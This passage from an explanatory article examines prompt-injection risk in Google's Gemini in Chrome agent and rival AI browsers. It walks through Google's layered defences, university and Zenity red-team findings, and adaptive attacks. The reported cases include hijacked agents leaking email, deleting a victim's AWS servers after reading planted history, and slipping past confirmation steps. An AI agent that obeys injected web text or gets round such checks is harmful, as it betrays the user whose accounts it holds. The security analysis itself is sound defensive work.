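# Gemini in Chrome and the dispute over prompt injection in AI browsers

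## What Gemini in Chrome does and how a web page can hijack it

Gemini in Chrome is an AI assistant built into Google's Chrome web browser. It runs on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. It answers questions in a side panel about the pages the user has open. Through a feature named auto browse, it also operates websites, clicking, typing and moving between them until it has finished a task the user described. An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages and act on them. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a rival agentic browser named Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI launched another, ChatGPT Atlas, built around its chatbot, that October.

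In all these products, the agent reads text written by strangers while it is logged in to the user's accounts, and a stranger can write text that the agent will treat as instructions. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. Google has published defences against it, and researchers outside the company have shown that they can hijack agents of this kind. The two sides disagree about how well the defences work.

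### The side panel and auto browse

The side panel stays open beside whatever tab the user is on. According to Google's launch post, *The new era of browsing*, testers used the panel to compare options across many tabs and to summarise product reviews from different sites. Rijo's *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews* (2026) reports that by November 2026 it could draw on up to ten open tabs, including retailers' product pages. The panel also connects to other Google services. For a user planning a conference trip, Gemini can find the old email with the event details, check Google Flights and draft a message telling colleagues the arrival time. A single conversation may therefore contain both the user's private mail and a web page that anybody could have written, even before the agent clicks on anything.

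Auto browse starts from a request in the same panel. According to Google's help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini draws up a plan and chooses which sites to visit, and the user checks the plan and presses a button to start. The agent then works in a tab marked with its own icon. The user can do something else in the meantime, take over the task or stop it. At some steps, such as paying, the agent is supposed to hand back control or ask first. Google suggests using auto browse to compare products, fill carts, book restaurants and fetch receipts. It can also copy information from a PDF into a web form. In one of the launch examples, the agent identifies the decorations in a photo of a party, finds similar ones for sale and puts them in a cart, keeping to a budget and applying discount codes.

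The agent can reach every site the user can, including those where the user is already signed in. This applies even to services the user has never connected to Gemini, so someone who declined to link Gmail to the assistant may still have an agent that can open Gmail in a tab. If the user permits it, Google Password Manager, Chrome's store of saved passwords, can sign the agent in to sites that require a login without revealing the password to Gemini. Once signed in, the agent can still read what the account contains.

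Google labels the agent experimental and tells users that they are responsible for its actions, including unexpected purchases. Sood (2026) writes in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* that many people keep their passwords and payment methods in Chrome and stay logged in to countless accounts there. Sood would hesitate to give an assistant access to them.

### Who can use it and what it costs

Google first launched the Gemini in Chrome assistant at its I/O conference in May 2025 (9to5Google, 2025), when it required a paid AI Pro or Ultra subscription (Thurrott, *Google Gemini is Now Available in Google Chrome for US Users*). On 18 September 2025, Google began opening it to everyone in the United States who used Chrome in English on a Mac or Windows computer. The same day, Torres (2025) promised in *Go behind the browser with Chrome's new AI features* that the assistant would learn to act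 on web pages "in the coming months", giving a haircut booking and the weekly groceries as examples.

Google launched the promised feature, auto browse, on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). It was available only to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. The question-answering assistant expanded faster, reaching Canada, New Zealand and India in March and desktop users in the United Kingdom on 14 July.

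On 30 July Google connected auto browse to Gemini Spark, an agent in the Gemini app that handles longer tasks. *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) announced that Spark could now use a person's logged-in accounts and saved passwords, with permission, to schedule apartment viewings or start booking a flight. The integration launched first in the United States. Spark can also work in a remote browser run by Google, for instance when the user's computer is off, but there it has to wait for the user whenever a site asks for a login. A hijacked agent in the remote browser will therefore find fewer accounts already open than one in the user's own Chrome.

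The assistant then came to Android. Dsilva announced in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (2026) that it was available to every Android user in the United States from 18 August, with auto browse for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers. It reached Android in India in October. Kanchwala reported in *Gemini In Google Chrome Now Live On Android In India* on 7 October that the assistant was free on Android there, but auto browse, on both desktop and Android, again required Pro or Ultra and a device set to English.

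Most recently, Jacob Bank, a vice president of product at Google, announced on 3 December 2026 that subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India would also get auto browse. AI Plus is sold in more than 160 countries and territories, and McNeal (2026) wrote the next day in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that it was unclear whether subscribers elsewhere would get the feature.

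In early December 2026, the assistant is free where Google offers it, but auto browse requires a subscription. AI Plus costs $4.99 a month in the United States, down from $7.99 before June (Ahmed, 2026, *Google AI Plus Just Got A Welcomed Upgrade*). AI Pro costs $19.99 and AI Ultra $99.99 (Sharma, 2026, *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change*). Pro subscribers can give the agent up to 20 multi-step tasks a day and Ultra subscribers up to 200, though Google published those limits before it added AI Plus. On iPhones and iPads, the assistant is available without auto browse.

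Google renamed Spark "Tasks" in October and made it free in six countries on 17 November (Steele, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*, 2026). Free Tasks probably does not include free auto browse in Chrome, since Bank's announcement two weeks later still tied that feature to a Google AI subscription.

### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an AI system will read, so that the system follows the attacker instead of the user. The content can be a web page, an email, a document or an image, and the instructions may be invisible to a person but readable by the model. Google says such instructions might, for example, tell the agent to post private information from the user's emails on a public website, or to forward the user's Gmail messages to an outside service without the user knowing.

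Indirect injection differs from a jailbreak, though people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to talk a model out of its maker's rules, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in fiction. The victim of an indirect injection is the user, who makes an ordinary request to which a third party secretly adds another. A model that refused every dangerous question from users could still be vulnerable, because the injected instruction need not look dangerous. For example, "Open the latest email and copy the code in it" is a reasonable instruction when it comes from the user.

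Suppose a user asks auto browse to buy a T-shirt. The agent goes to a well-known shop, finds a shirt and reads the customer reviews to check whether it runs small. One review, written for AI agents, contains an instruction to fetch some data from the user's email and put it where the reviewer can see it. If the model treats this instruction as part of its task, it opens the mailbox, where the user is already signed in, and passes the data to the attacker. The attacker only had to post a review on a legitimate shop's website, without touching the user's computer or luring the user to a suspicious site.

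Even a capable model can follow instructions in a stranger's review, which any person would know to ignore, because of how text reaches the model. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text converted into numbers. In an agent, the surrounding software assembles that sequence from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the contents of the current page and a record of the steps so far. The model then computes its next output from the whole sequence. Developers mark the boundaries between these parts and train models to give the parts different authority. But the marks are part of the same sequence, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them. No separate mechanism inside the model prevents a sentence in the review from influencing the output the way a sentence from the user does.

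Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and careless programs pasted them into database queries, where they ran. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the query and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Nobody has an equally reliable fix for language models, which are useful because they interpret whatever text they receive.

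An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds on a page. Shopping sites contain legitimate ones, such as "choose a size before adding to cart" or "enter your postcode to see delivery times", and an agent that ignored them could not buy a T-shirt. The model has to distinguish instructions that serve the user's request from those that do not, and an attacker can reword a malicious instruction until it looks legitimate. Training can make the model much better at telling them apart, which lowers the attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Even at a low rate, some attempts work, and an attacker can easily post another review.

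### How an agent crosses the boundaries between websites

Since long before AI agents, browsers have protected against hostile pages by keeping websites separate. They identify each site by its origin, which is the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. A bank's website and a shop's have different origins, and so do the encrypted and unencrypted versions of the same site.

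The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops scripts on one origin from reading the data of another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, give the example of a user who has a bank open in one tab and an attacker's website in another. The attacker's page can run its own code, but that code cannot read the balance in the bank tab or the bank's cookies, the small files that keep the user logged in. If the attacker's page loads the bank in a frame, the user may see the bank there, but the code around the frame still cannot read it unless the bank explicitly allows it. The policy mostly restricts reading. A page has always been able to send data to other origins, for instance by submitting a form, so the protection depends on keeping the page from getting the user's data in the first place.

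Site Isolation is a second barrier in case the first fails. It puts pages from different sites in separate processes, each with its own memory. (A "site" is a little broader than an origin, since subdomains of one domain normally count together.) If the bank and the hostile page shared a process, an attacker who found a bug in Chrome's page-drawing code might read the bank's data directly from memory. With separate processes, the bank's data should be out of reach even if the attacker exploits such a bug. This separation became more urgent in January 2018 with the disclosure of Spectre, a family of processor flaws that let code infer the contents of memory it had no permission to read. Chrome turned on Site Isolation by default for desktop users that year.

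Neither barrier restricts the user, who can copy a balance from the bank tab and paste it into the attacker's page. An agent that reads and types into pages like a person has the same freedom, except where its makers restrict it. In the T-shirt case, no script on the shop's page could have read the user's mail, but the agent has the user's access to it. The agent reads the mail on one origin, keeps the text in its working context, and types it into a box on another. No script has read across origins, so the same-origin policy has nothing to block, and running the pages in separate processes doesn't help when the agent can see both.

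This can happen even when the user only asks for a summary of a page, as in an attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe. The page is malicious and embeds a sensitive site. The agent includes the embedded material in its summary, then enters the summary into a form that goes to the attacker. The attack works only if the sensitive site allows other pages to embed it and has fairly relaxed cookie settings. A malicious advertisement inside a respectable page can also steal from the page around it. And an agent that can type into another site can forge the user's actions there as well as leak what it reads. They conclude that when an agent has this kind of access, the separation between websites is only as strong as the agent's ability to resist injected instructions.

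## Google's case: several layers of defence make the agent safe enough to release

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), written by a member of Chrome's security team, set out Google's defences on 8 December 2025, about seven weeks before auto browse launched. It concedes that the planner, the main Gemini model that reads pages and proposes the agent's next action, is "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection because it has to read untrusted web content. Google aims to make attacks difficult and costly, and does not claim that its agent can resist all of them. An attacker has to get past several defences, some of which limit what a hijacked planner can do.

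Some of these defences are fixed rules, written in ordinary code, that check an action against a list or condition and give the same result every time. Others rely on a model's judgement, which is sometimes wrong. An attacker may be able to change the model's judgement by rewording an injection. Rewording doesn't change a fixed rule, though the attacker may find a case the rule doesn't cover.

### Training the planner and scanning the page

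Two of the defences act on the planner. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model treats it as data, not instructions. Chrome uses it to make the planner strongly prefer user and system instructions over anything on the page. Google also trains Gemini on known attacks. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, used an automated system to write injections aimed at sensitive information, then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. It reported a lower attack success rate and little effect on normal tasks. Both techniques make the planner less likely to follow instructions on the page, but neither blocks an action.

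A separate classifier checks every page for injections while the planner works out its next step. If it flags content as a deliberate attempt to turn the model against the user's goal, Chrome stops the agent from acting on that content. Chrome also has older protections against dangerous sites and scams, but they are little help against an injection hidden in a review on a reputable shop's site. Catching that depends on the classifier, which Parker says cannot flag everything.

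### A second model that does not read the page

The User Alignment Critic is another model built on Gemini. Each time the planner proposes an action, the critic receives a description of it without the unfiltered web content that led to it, so an injection on the page cannot directly influence the critic. The critic checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal, then approves or vetoes it. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and tries another plan, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

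Parker credits two earlier designs as partial inspiration. The older is the dual-LLM (large language model) pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in April 2023 in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It divides the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools such as email, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them under variable names.

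If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores the text as variable 1. The privileged model then requests a summary of variable 1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as variable 2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display variable 2, without ever receiving the text of the email or the summary. A malicious email can distort the summary, but it can't make the assistant send anything. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

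*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, identifies a further gap and proposes a system named CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the gap with the paper's example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from the meeting notes, but an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different address. The assistant then performs the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

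In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before any model reads the notes. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. An address extracted from the notes inherits their untrusted tag. Under a fixed rule, the interpreter lets the program send the email only if the recipient is trusted, and otherwise asks the user.

This gives two guarantees. Text in the notes cannot add a step, because the program is already complete. A value also cannot reach a tool if its tags and the rules forbid it, however persuasive the text is. The second guarantee is only as good as the rules, which somebody has to write and maintain. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this and says prompt injection is "not fully solved".

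The isolation also means that agents complete fewer tasks, especially of the kind a browser agent does. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. Because the planner cannot see the screen, it has to write instructions in advance for whatever might appear there, such as a cookie notice or a login page. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for agents that call named functions such as "send email".

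They tested the system on OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks. One group of 109 tasks appears to be those that an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had completed. With the isolation in place, the agent completed 62 (57%) with five attempts at each task and 31 (28%) with one. The higher figure counts a task as done if any of the five attempts worked, which is generous for an agent that spends money. Foerster and colleagues expect the loss of performance to shrink as planning models improve.

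Chrome's design avoids most of this drawback because the planner reads the page at every step and can respond to what it finds, as shopping usually requires. But it gives up CaMeL's guarantees. The planner may already be following an attacker's instructions when it proposes an action, so the critic may be judging a description of an action that a hijacked planner chose. Parker says only that the web cannot poison the critic "directly". The critic also makes a judgement where CaMeL applies a rule, and Parker describes nothing like CaMeL's tags, which would show that a delivery address came from a stranger's review.

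### Limits on where the agent can go

Agent Origin Sets extend the browser's long-standing separation of websites to the agent. For each task, Chrome is meant to keep one list of origins the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. A gating function decides which origins belong on the lists. When the planner tries to open a new origin, or a page moves to one by itself, a variant of the critic checks whether that origin is relevant to the task, again without reading web content. A model therefore makes the decision, but the browser's own code can enforce it by never sending the agent anything from an origin outside the lists.

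In the full design, this hides most advertisements from the agent, because they usually sit in frames from other origins and Chrome withholds any frame whose origin is not on a list. It would also block the embedded-site attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner described. It does not hide customer reviews, because they are part of the shop's own page.

The first release was simpler and tracked only the read-writable origins. Parker said Google would tune the system after seeing how it affected users' tasks. The post doesn't explain how this version handles a site that the agent only needs to read. If such a site has to go on the single list, the agent can also type into it, and a hijacked agent could leave stolen data there.

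Even complete lists would restrict only where data can go. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about conventional sandboxes, which limit a program to permitted resources. It argues that if the program may send email, an injected instruction can still put sensitive data into a plausible message.

The planner could also leak data through a web address. An address can carry text after the site's name, and the site's owner can read that text when the request arrives. Chrome therefore applies a fixed rule that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. This rule should block an address that the planner has built from someone's private email.

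Besides content from web pages, the planner receives the results of tool calls, for example to other services. Chrome separates calls that read from calls that write, and checks that they suit the task. But Montti (2026), in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, reports that Chrome's own guidance on WebMCP, a way for websites to offer tools to agents, warns that attackers can manipulate agents through tools the agents are built to trust.

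### Asking the user

Some confirmations follow fixed rules. Chrome asks before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banking and medical sites, and before Google Password Manager signs the agent in anywhere. Other confirmations depend on recognising that a step is important. Parker writes that before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask permission or leave the step to the user.

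The auto browse help page has a longer list. Google says the agent aims to ask before it submits a web form, changes the user's data or schedules an event, and may ask the user to take over when a task involves creating an account or accepting terms of service. Google also warns that the agent might complete a purchase without permission. It lists this among the agent's ordinary mistakes, but an attacker benefits just as much when the agent fails to ask.

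In Google's marketing to businesses, Berschadski (2026) writes in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. Parker and the help page say only that Chrome tries to get that approval, and their description is safer to rely on.

A pause also works only if the user reads the screen. In 2023, Willison predicted that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, because an assistant exists to spare them tedious work. On its help page, Google calls monitoring the most important protection and says the safeguards are not meant to replace it. But much of auto browse's appeal is that people can do something else while it works.

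### The T-shirt order, layer by layer

In the T-shirt example, a review on the shop's page contains an instruction to leak data from the user's email. Spotlighting and training should lead the planner to ignore the review, and the classifier should flag it. If these defences fail and the planner proposes opening the user's mailbox, the gating function should block the request, because the mailbox is a new origin with no obvious connection to buying a shirt. That mismatch probably makes the gating function Chrome's best chance to stop the attack.

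But the planner may already have access to the mail if the user shared a mail tab with Gemini or used its Gmail connection earlier in the same chat. The planner then does not need to open the mailbox, but it still has to get the data out. If it writes the data into a web address, the fixed rule on addresses should stop it. If it types the data into a new review on the shop's site, the origin limits allow that, since the agent needs to click and type there to buy the shirt. The critic should veto the action because posting a review does not help to buy anything. If the critic approves it, the agent should still ask the user before submitting the form.

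The attacker therefore needs several defences to fail together. How unlikely that is depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If three model-based checks each missed one attack in ten, independently of one another, one attack in a thousand would pass all three, compared with one in ten if they all missed the same attacks. Google has not said which case is closer to Chrome's. The critic reads different material from the planner, which should make them less likely to miss the same attacks, but Google built both on Gemini.

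An attack that resembles the task can get past many more of these defences. For example, text on the shop's page might steer the agent to a different, more expensive shirt, or get it to enter someone else's delivery address. The agent never leaves the shop, so the gating function has nothing to block, and the planner doesn't have to write a suspicious web address. Parker's diagram includes adding a T-shirt to the cart as an example of an action the critic approves.

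The critic might still reject the action if the user asked for a blue shirt under $25 and the description of the action includes the colour and price. If the user asked only for "a T-shirt", almost any shirt matches the request. The critic could detect a wrong address only if it had the right one to compare it with, and Parker does not list what the description contains. Spotlighting, training and the classifier still apply, since they deal with the text itself, but a sentence recommending another shirt looks much like ordinary advice on a shopping page.

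The remaining defence is the pause before payment. In Parker's illustration, the agent stops at the payment page and asks the user to finish the order. The user will catch either change if they check the item, the price and the address rather than click through.

CaMeL could better protect the delivery address, because a rule could require it to come from the user and the interpreter would reject one that came from the page. It would do less to prevent the agent from choosing the wrong shirt, because that choice has to depend on the content of the shop's page. Foerster and colleagues found a similar problem with an isolated agent. They could not add steps to its plan, but they could deceive the model that read the screen into choosing the wrong branch. Rules about data are also hard to apply to an agent that works by clicking, because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning.

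### Testing, bounties and the unpublished success rate

Google tests these defences together through automated red-teaming, in which it attacks its own product. Security researchers write a varied set of attacks, language models expand it, and the system builds malicious websites in a sandbox to test whether they can misdirect the agent. Google gives priority to attacks that could reach many people, through social media posts or advertisements, and to those that could do lasting harm, such as by making payments or stealing login details. Engineers measure how often attacks succeed to see whether a change to Chrome has helped. Chrome's automatic updates then deliver fixes quickly.

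Google also pays outsiders to find flaws it missed. Chrome's bounty programme offers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the agent's security boundaries. A separate programme covers Google's AI products. SecurityWeek reports that this programme pays a top reward of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data.

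Later posts from Google describe much the same design. In August 2026 Berschadski again presented the critic, the origin limits and the approvals as its three pillars, but did not say whether Chrome had begun to track read-only origins separately. Companies that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium can also apply their data-loss rules to the agent, for instance to block transfers of financial data to public AI models, and an agent cannot open or export data that the employee has no right to. Sood reported that when Google connected its Spark agent to Chrome in July, it kept the approvals for sensitive actions and included protections against injection.

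Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes the defences of Google's office software rather than Chrome, but acknowledges that injection in general is not a problem a company can solve once and move on from. One practical advantage of fixed rules, Gavish explains, is that engineers can block a new attack faster by changing a setting than by retraining a model. To measure a defence, the team runs simulated attacks on apps such as Gmail with the defence on and then off. Gavish says that training has reduced the success rate of attacks, but gives no figure.

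Parker and Berschadski give no attack success rate for Chrome's agent either, although Parker's account shows that Google measures one. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) describes a model designed mainly to operate web browsers and lists instructions hidden in websites as a risk. It reports how often the model completes web tasks (69% of the time on one benchmark) but not how often injections succeed.

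Google has since published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a much newer model. Testing any model alone would measure only how well a planner built on it resists injections. A success rate for auto browse would also have to account for the attacks that the critic, the origin limits and the user stop after the planner fails.

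## The critics' case: the weakness lies in the design of AI browsers

The critics' main argument would stand even if any particular attack failed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, start from a point Google concedes, that a model that reads untrusted pages will sometimes follow instructions in them. An agent that can read a bank's page and type into an attacker's page gets around the same-origin policy without any bug in the browser, so keeping the user's balance private depends on the model ignoring the attacker's text. Better training makes a leak less likely, but it cannot restore the policy's protection, which held whatever text a page contained. On this view, the protection has to come from the software around the model.

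The security consultancy Trail of Bits reached the same conclusion in January in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), after using exploits to steal data from agentic browsers. It urged developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents. Trail of Bits did not name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so its exploits are not evidence about Chrome in particular.

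Google accepts much of this. Parker wrote that an unrestricted agent, once compromised, can create "effectively a Site Isolation bypass", and offered Agent Origin Sets as the remedy. The disagreement is therefore about whether Chrome restricts the agent's access tightly enough. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant to a task, and how well that decision withstands malicious input. Google answers that the gating function is never exposed to web content, though it does process requests from a planner that has been.

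### What the University of Washington tests found

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. Besides Chrome, Atlas and Comet, they tested Claude in Chrome (an extension made by Anthropic), Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Brave's Leo assistant and Firefox's AI mode. On one of their test web pages, they wrote that a fictional Alice liked cats, and in a frame embedded from a different domain, they wrote that she liked horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. One answer that included horses was enough to show that the agent had read across origins. When an agent failed or refused, they repeated the test at least three times in new chats.

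Another page contained instructions to type a word into each of two boxes, and the user asked the agent to follow them. This test favored the attacker, since a real victim would not ask the agent to obey the page.

| Product | Read a frame from another origin | Typed into a page at the user's request | Followed the test page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas in agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
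| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in auto browse | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave, Edge and Firefox | No | No | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's summary-and-form theft worked only on Atlas. In one version the page took data from a frame embedded in it, and in another the frame took data from the page around it. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end injection, and the researchers themselves call the injection in their demonstration simplified. The experiment is good evidence that Atlas would carry data from one origin to another, but weaker evidence of how easily an attacker could have made it do so.

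In Chrome, the researchers found the preconditions for the same theft but no injection that worked. They also found the preconditions for forging the user's actions on another site. Google launched auto browse during the study, and before then Gemini could not type into pages. The paper ties both sets of preconditions to auto browse. It does not specify whether auto browse or the ordinary side panel answered the question about Alice's animals.

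Whether the side panel or auto browse read the frame matters for judging Google's claim that Chrome hides unrelated frames from the agent. Google says the origin limits apply to the agent's tasks on the web, and it lets the planner use pages that the user has chosen to share. If the side panel read the frame while answering a question about the open page, the result is compatible with Google's account. If auto browse read it, the frame got past a protection in Google's full design, but that protection relies on the list of read-only origins, which the first release did not track. So the study shows that Gemini in Chrome could read a frame from another origin in early 2026, but not that a working origin limit failed.

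Even if the side panel was responsible, text that entered the conversation through a summary could still be there when the auto browse agent begins to click. Chrome carried the context of a chat from one tab to another in these tests, and auto browse starts from the same panel.

Gemini in Chrome did better than its rivals in some respects. It read other tabs only with the user's permission. Unlike Atlas and Claude in Chrome, it did not report text in hidden page elements, where an attacker might put instructions. It also did not read passwords masked by dots, whereas Claude and Atlas in agent mode did.

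One of the attacks that Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe needs no prompt injection. Chrome, Atlas and Comet could draw on earlier chats when answering a new question. If a user visits a fake bank site and the agent summarises it, the agent could supply the site's false phone number when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not test this attack on a real phishing page. It would be hard for Google's defences to handle, because spotlighting is meant to stop the model from obeying text on a page, and a false phone number is not an instruction.

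Google, Microsoft and Brave acknowledged the findings. Anthropic and Firefox had not responded by June 2026, when the University of Washington reported that Perplexity, like OpenAI, had declined the report. Roesner described "really good exchanges" with Google but did not say how the company had answered. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the research, and Microsoft's Edge came out among the safer products because Copilot could not act on pages. The paper also reports a weakness in Edge, which was the only browser whose agent freely read several tabs from different origins.

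### Zenity's attacks on Gemini in Chrome

The Washington study left open whether anyone could hijack Chrome's agent. Zenity, an Israeli company that sells security software for AI agents, reported in August 2026 that it had hijacked it. At Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, its researchers demonstrated attacks on Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Edge.

Zenity's *0Click Exploits Against Agentic Browsers* reports that Gemini deleted live servers that the victim rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The attackers had planted false entries in the browser's history, and Gemini later read them and treated them as facts about the user. The entries stay in the history until someone clears it. Zenity presents its attacks as needing no click from the victim, but planting the entries takes one click, by either the user or the agent.

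The attack probably depends on Gemini in Chrome's ability to search the user's history, which Google says can find, for example, a recipe from last week. The titles and addresses in that history come from websites, so a stranger can influence them, yet they reach the model looking like a record of what the user did. Parker describes a classifier that checks every page the agent sees, but does not mention one for history.

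Several of Google's other defences should still have applied. The agent would normally need the gating function's approval to open the AWS site, and it is supposed to try to pause before consequential steps such as deleting a server. Zenity doesn't say in its summary how the attack got past these defences, how many attempts there were, or whether the user approved anything. If the user had asked for help with the servers, AWS would have been a relevant origin, and false history could have misled the agent about which servers to delete. If the user had asked for something unrelated, more of Chrome's defences must have failed.

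In a second attack on Chrome, Zenity reached programs running on the victim's own computer. Developers often run tools controlled through a browser page at a local address, and these tools tend to accept any connection from the same machine. Chrome tried to keep the agent away from local pages, but Zenity reports that it quickly bypassed the block. Gemini then used a Jupyter notebook, a tool for running code from a web page, to give the attackers remote control of the machine. The attack mainly threatens developers, since most people do not run such software, but it exposed a weakness in a barrier that was supposed to work regardless of the model's behavior.

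Press coverage mixed up the two attacks. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026) attributes the deletion of the AWS servers to access to local programs, whereas Zenity attributes it to the planted history. Zenity is the better source because its researchers carried out the attack.

The attacks on other browsers bear on two of Google's defences. Zenity took over accounts through Claude in Chrome even in the mode where Claude asks before acting, which is a warning against relying too much on confirmations. Atlas was barred from pressing the final purchase button on Amazon, so the hijacked agent asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order. A rule that blocks one route to a purchase may leave another open. Similarly, Zenity twice bypassed Perplexity's block on reading local files.

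Zenity's review of the conference links to technical accounts of the Claude and Atlas attacks but to none for Gemini, so outsiders have much less to check the Chrome claims against. Zenity also announced $125 million in new funding that week and stands to gain if customers fear AI agents. But it presented the work to an expert audience, and the research won a 2026 Pwnie Award, a prize given by security researchers, according to Risky Bulletin's *Pwnie Awards 2026 winners*. The attacks probably happened as described, but Zenity doesn't say how often they would succeed against an ordinary user.

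Zenity reported the attacks to all five vendors before publishing. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* (2026) reports that some issued fixes and others argued that the behaviour was intended, but it does not place Google in either group. Zenity itself credits Perplexity with a fix and mentions none from Google. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* (2026) reports that the attacks on two rivals, Claude and Atlas, remained unpatched in August, months after Zenity reported them. OpenAI was due to close Atlas on 9 August.

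Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, told CTech, "This is not a bug we can patch away." He is right about the general problem, but his claim is too broad for these two attacks on Chrome. Google could stop the agent from reading history during a task, or close the route to local programs. Either change would block a known attack, even if the model remained easy to fool.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

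An agent's defence can block nearly all of the thousands of known injections a company tests it against and still be weak, because real attackers can study it and write new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the original reported attack success rates were near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

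Much of this tuning can be automated. A program writes many versions of an injection, tries them, scores how close each came to the attacker's goal and builds the next batch from the best ones. The researchers also used human attackers. The defences they broke included two types that Chrome uses, spotlighting and classifiers that screen text for injections.

A low success rate also offers less protection when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each new version of an attack has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 100 versions has a 63% chance that at least one works, and one who tries 300 has a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and a good defence may block many similar attacks at once. But an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on their own copy of Chrome. At Google's limit of 200 tasks a day for Ultra subscribers, 300 attempts would take two days.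 Chrome also shows the user a log of the agent's steps, which could help an attacker see where an attempt failed.

The finding casts most doubt on the Chrome defences that depend on a model's judgement of the page, namely spotlighting, training and the classifier. The User Alignment Critic is a harder target because it never sees the page. An attacker would have to find text that makes the planner propose a harmful action whose description still looks like part of the task. *The Attacker Moves Second* did not test Chrome or a combination of defences like Google's, so its 90% figure is not an estimate for auto browse. The paper does give a reason to distrust any low attack success rate measured only with a fixed set of attacks.

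Google responds with automated red-teaming and quick updates, which help most against attacks that spread widely enough for Google to notice. An attacker who uses a new injection against a few chosen people may finish before any fix arrives. Fixed limits, such as the rule on web addresses written by the model, help more against these targeted attacks because an attacker cannot bypass them just by rewording the injection.

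### Extensions that take over the AI panel

Other attacks target the Gemini panel rather than the model. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a flaw to Google (later labelled CVE-2026-0628) that let a malicious browser extension with only basic permissions take over the panel. The extension could then turn on the camera and microphone, take screenshots of any website and read files on the computer. Defences against prompt injection would not have helped, because the attacker's code was running inside the panel.

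CVE-2026-0628 was an ordinary programming flaw, not a prompt injection. Exploiting it required the victim to install a malicious extension, but nobody had to deceive the model. A patch can close such a flaw completely, and Google released one in early January 2026, about three weeks before auto browse launched. BragJack, made public in September 2026, also involved malicious extensions taking over an AI panel.

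These flaws still support part of the critics' argument. To be useful, the panel needs access that browsers deny to ordinary web pages, so a bug that might otherwise expose one site can expose the camera or the user's files. Palo Alto Networks sells a secure browser to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in this point, but Google's patch confirms the flaw was real.

### Block it, limit it or supervise it

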